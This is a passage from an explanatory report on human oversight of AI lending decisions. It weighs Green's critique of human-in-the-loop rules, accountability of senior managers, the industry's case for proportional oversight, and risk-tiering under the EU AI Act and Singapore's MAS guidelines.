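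The evidence supports a narrower rule, under which a person reviews cases where a mistake would do serious harm and the reviewer can find information missing from the model's inputs. For personal loans, that might mean reviewing every refusal. If the lender in the example automatically refuses 1,200 applicants a month, reviewing them all would take 400 hours, the work of fewer than three full-time underwriters. The lender should first test whether those reviews correct more decisions than they make worse. The argument from dignity doesn't require a review of every case, since a lender can give people a real hearing when they ask for one.

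### Green's case for testing oversight first

Green, who also ran the Lending Club experiments with Chen, thinks that rules requiring a human overseer can make matters worse. Green examined 41 policy documents on government algorithms, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws, and argues that most research suggests people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. Green also argues that the policies therefore make faulty tools look acceptable, because officials can point to the person supervising the tool. When a tool fails, the agency and its supplier can blame that person.

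The same thing could happen at a bank. A vendor offers a mortgage tool that often misjudges freelancers, and the risk department objects. The sales department replies that an underwriter makes the final decision, so the bank buys the tool. A year later, the bank disciplines two underwriters for following the tool's bad advice.

Green proposes a two-stage process as an alternative to banning algorithms or letting them run unsupervised. An agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that it improves human decisions and that the planned oversight works. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, suits the task badly or can't be trusted, the agency shouldn't use it even with a human overseer. The agency would then publish its justification, and could use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

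A lender could adopt the first stage at fairly low cost by taking old mortgage files that each contain a known trap, such as a job that ends next month, and having underwriters decide half of them with the tool and half without. It would need about 95 files in each group to tell a 40% failure rate from a 60% one with reasonable confidence. It should add some ordinary files to see whether the tool also leads underwriters into errors they would otherwise avoid. Testing only ordinary files would require much larger groups, because telling a 4% error rate from a 6% one takes nearly 1,900 files in each.

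The second stage is harder to transfer because a bank has no voters. The closest equivalent in EU law is the fundamental rights impact assessment, but the authority doesn't have to approve it, and the lender doesn't have to show that its overseers catch errors. Requiring lenders to include their test results would bring the assessment much closer to Green's proposal without requiring prior approval for every model.

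People improved decisions in Costello and colleagues' experiment and in Wang and colleagues', so critics could argue that Green is too pessimistic about human ability in lending. But these results strengthen the case for testing, because they suggest that oversight works in some arrangements and fails in others.

The second flaw Green identifies is harder to test, since nobody can observe which tools an institution would have rejected without a human overseer, but Uber's reliance on reviewers whose work it couldn't demonstrate fits the pattern. Green's definition of oversight covers only a person's judgment at the moment the algorithm produces a particular result. The critique therefore applies mainly to advisory systems and referrals, and much less to random file checks or the power to stop a model.

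### Accountability without a person in every case

In May 2026, Alexander reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) had also questioned the value of a human in the loop and suggested that overall accountability matters more. In June 2026, the FSB, which coordinates the work of financial regulators around the world, proposed 12 "sound practices" on AI for senior managers, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026).

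A good reason to focus on senior managers is that they can fix the causes of errors. An underwriter who notices a misread payslip can correct one file, but a manager can replace the software, hire more staff or withdraw the product. Holding managers responsible also makes it harder to blame junior employees. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) cites a warning from medicine about a "moral crumple zone", in which the people nearest to an AI system take the blame for failures they couldn't have understood.

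But accountability usually begins only after something has gone wrong and someone has noticed. A bank's managers may never hear about applicants who were wrongly refused, so they face little accountability for those refusals unless someone measures how often they happen. Holding a manager responsible also doesn't help an applicant who needs a car next week.

No experiment appears to have tested whether naming an accountable manager reduces wrong loan decisions. The Wells Fargo case suggests that naming one wouldn't be enough by itself, because the manager would still have needed a test of the bank's failed correction and a reason to ask for one.

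Accountability and case review correct different mistakes, so a lender shouldn't treat them as alternatives. For card limits, where nobody can read all the cases, a manager who answers for the error rate probably helps more than a few hundred extra reviews. For mortgages, the lender needs both. An EU lender must assign competent people to oversee a high-risk system, whatever its managers have agreed to answer for.

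### The industry's case for proportionality

Financial firms generally want regulators to scale their demands to the risk. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for about 150 banks, asset managers and other firms in Asia's financial markets, argued to the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, that risk depends on how a firm uses AI, how much the firm relies on it and what the effects might be. It wanted stricter rules for high-impact or client-facing uses and lighter ones for internal tools such as IT helpdesk bots.

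ASIFMA also opposed keeping a full record of every AI model, system and use, because the work might discourage firms from adopting AI at all. It wanted firms to use their existing risk committees instead of creating new ones. These points are reasonable, since documenting a helpdesk bot takes time that staff could spend checking loan refusals.

Lenders would rate their own systems, and they could save money by rating the risk too low. Labels such as "internal" make this easier. Customers never see a tool that reads payslips, and it makes no recommendation, but its errors can turn an approval into a refusal. ASIFMA accepts that being internal shouldn't settle a tool's risk rating. It would be better to base the rating on what happens to the applicant if the tool is wrong and nobody notices.

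ASIFMA is also mostly right that complexity is a poor measure of risk. The Commonwealth Bank calculator that ignored customers' housing costs was simple software. But complexity deserves some weight, because mistakes can take longer to find in hundreds of decision trees than in a scorecard.

The evidence therefore supports proportionate oversight if lenders have to base it on measured results. A lender that wants to review fewer files should be able to show that its reviewers currently find almost no errors and would notice one if it were there.

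### How published schemes sort AI by risk

The AI Act sorts systems mainly by what they are for, which is predictable but doesn't separate a card limit from a mortgage.

Kandikatla and Radeljić match the form of oversight to the level of risk. For low-risk systems, people monitor the results and step in when something looks wrong. For medium- and high-risk systems, a person takes part in the decisions. In a third arrangement, "human-in-command", people keep ultimate authority over the system, including its objectives. The scheme is easy to apply, but it assumes that involving a person in each decision is the stronger safeguard, which isn't always true. If card limits counted as medium-risk, the lender would have to involve someone in 30,000 decisions a month, and that person would probably catch fewer problems than a good alarm and checks on a random sample.

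Singapore's approach is more flexible. MAS issued its final guidelines on 7 October 2026. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), they cover all financial institutions and AI technologies, including third-party AI, but let firms adapt their approach to their own risks. Under the November 2025 draft, firms would rate those risks by assessing at least a system's impact, its complexity and their reliance on it, according to *Singapore*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie. Including reliance matters because a bank can rely heavily on a system that only advises, which a rating based on autonomy alone would miss.

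The draft also expected firms to allow for automation bias and decision fatigue, and to document when people intervened, according to Lexplosion Solutions' *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* (2026). Decision fatigue means that people's judgment gets worse after many decisions in a row, which matters for an underwriter on the fiftieth file of the day.

Firms have until 7 October 2027 to meet the expectations on board oversight and risk management systems. The controls on how they build and run AI follow a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The draft listed human oversight among those later controls. If the final text does too, a Singapore bank's board will have to oversee AI risk for a year before its underwriters face any specific expectations under the guidelines. Tan (2026) reports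 in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that MAS also plans to consult in 2027 on whether firms need more guidance on AI agents.

Under the Singapore draft, firms would rate each risk twice, before and after accounting for their controls. The second rating is easy to get wrong. A lender might rate its mortgage system as high-risk, then lower the rating to medium because an underwriter reads every file. That assumes the underwriter catches the errors, which the lender needs to test. In the earlier test with planted errors, underwriters caught 70% of wrong incomes but only 7% of jobs that were about to end. Those results would justify a much lower rating for the risk of wrong incomes and almost no change for the risk of jobs about to end.
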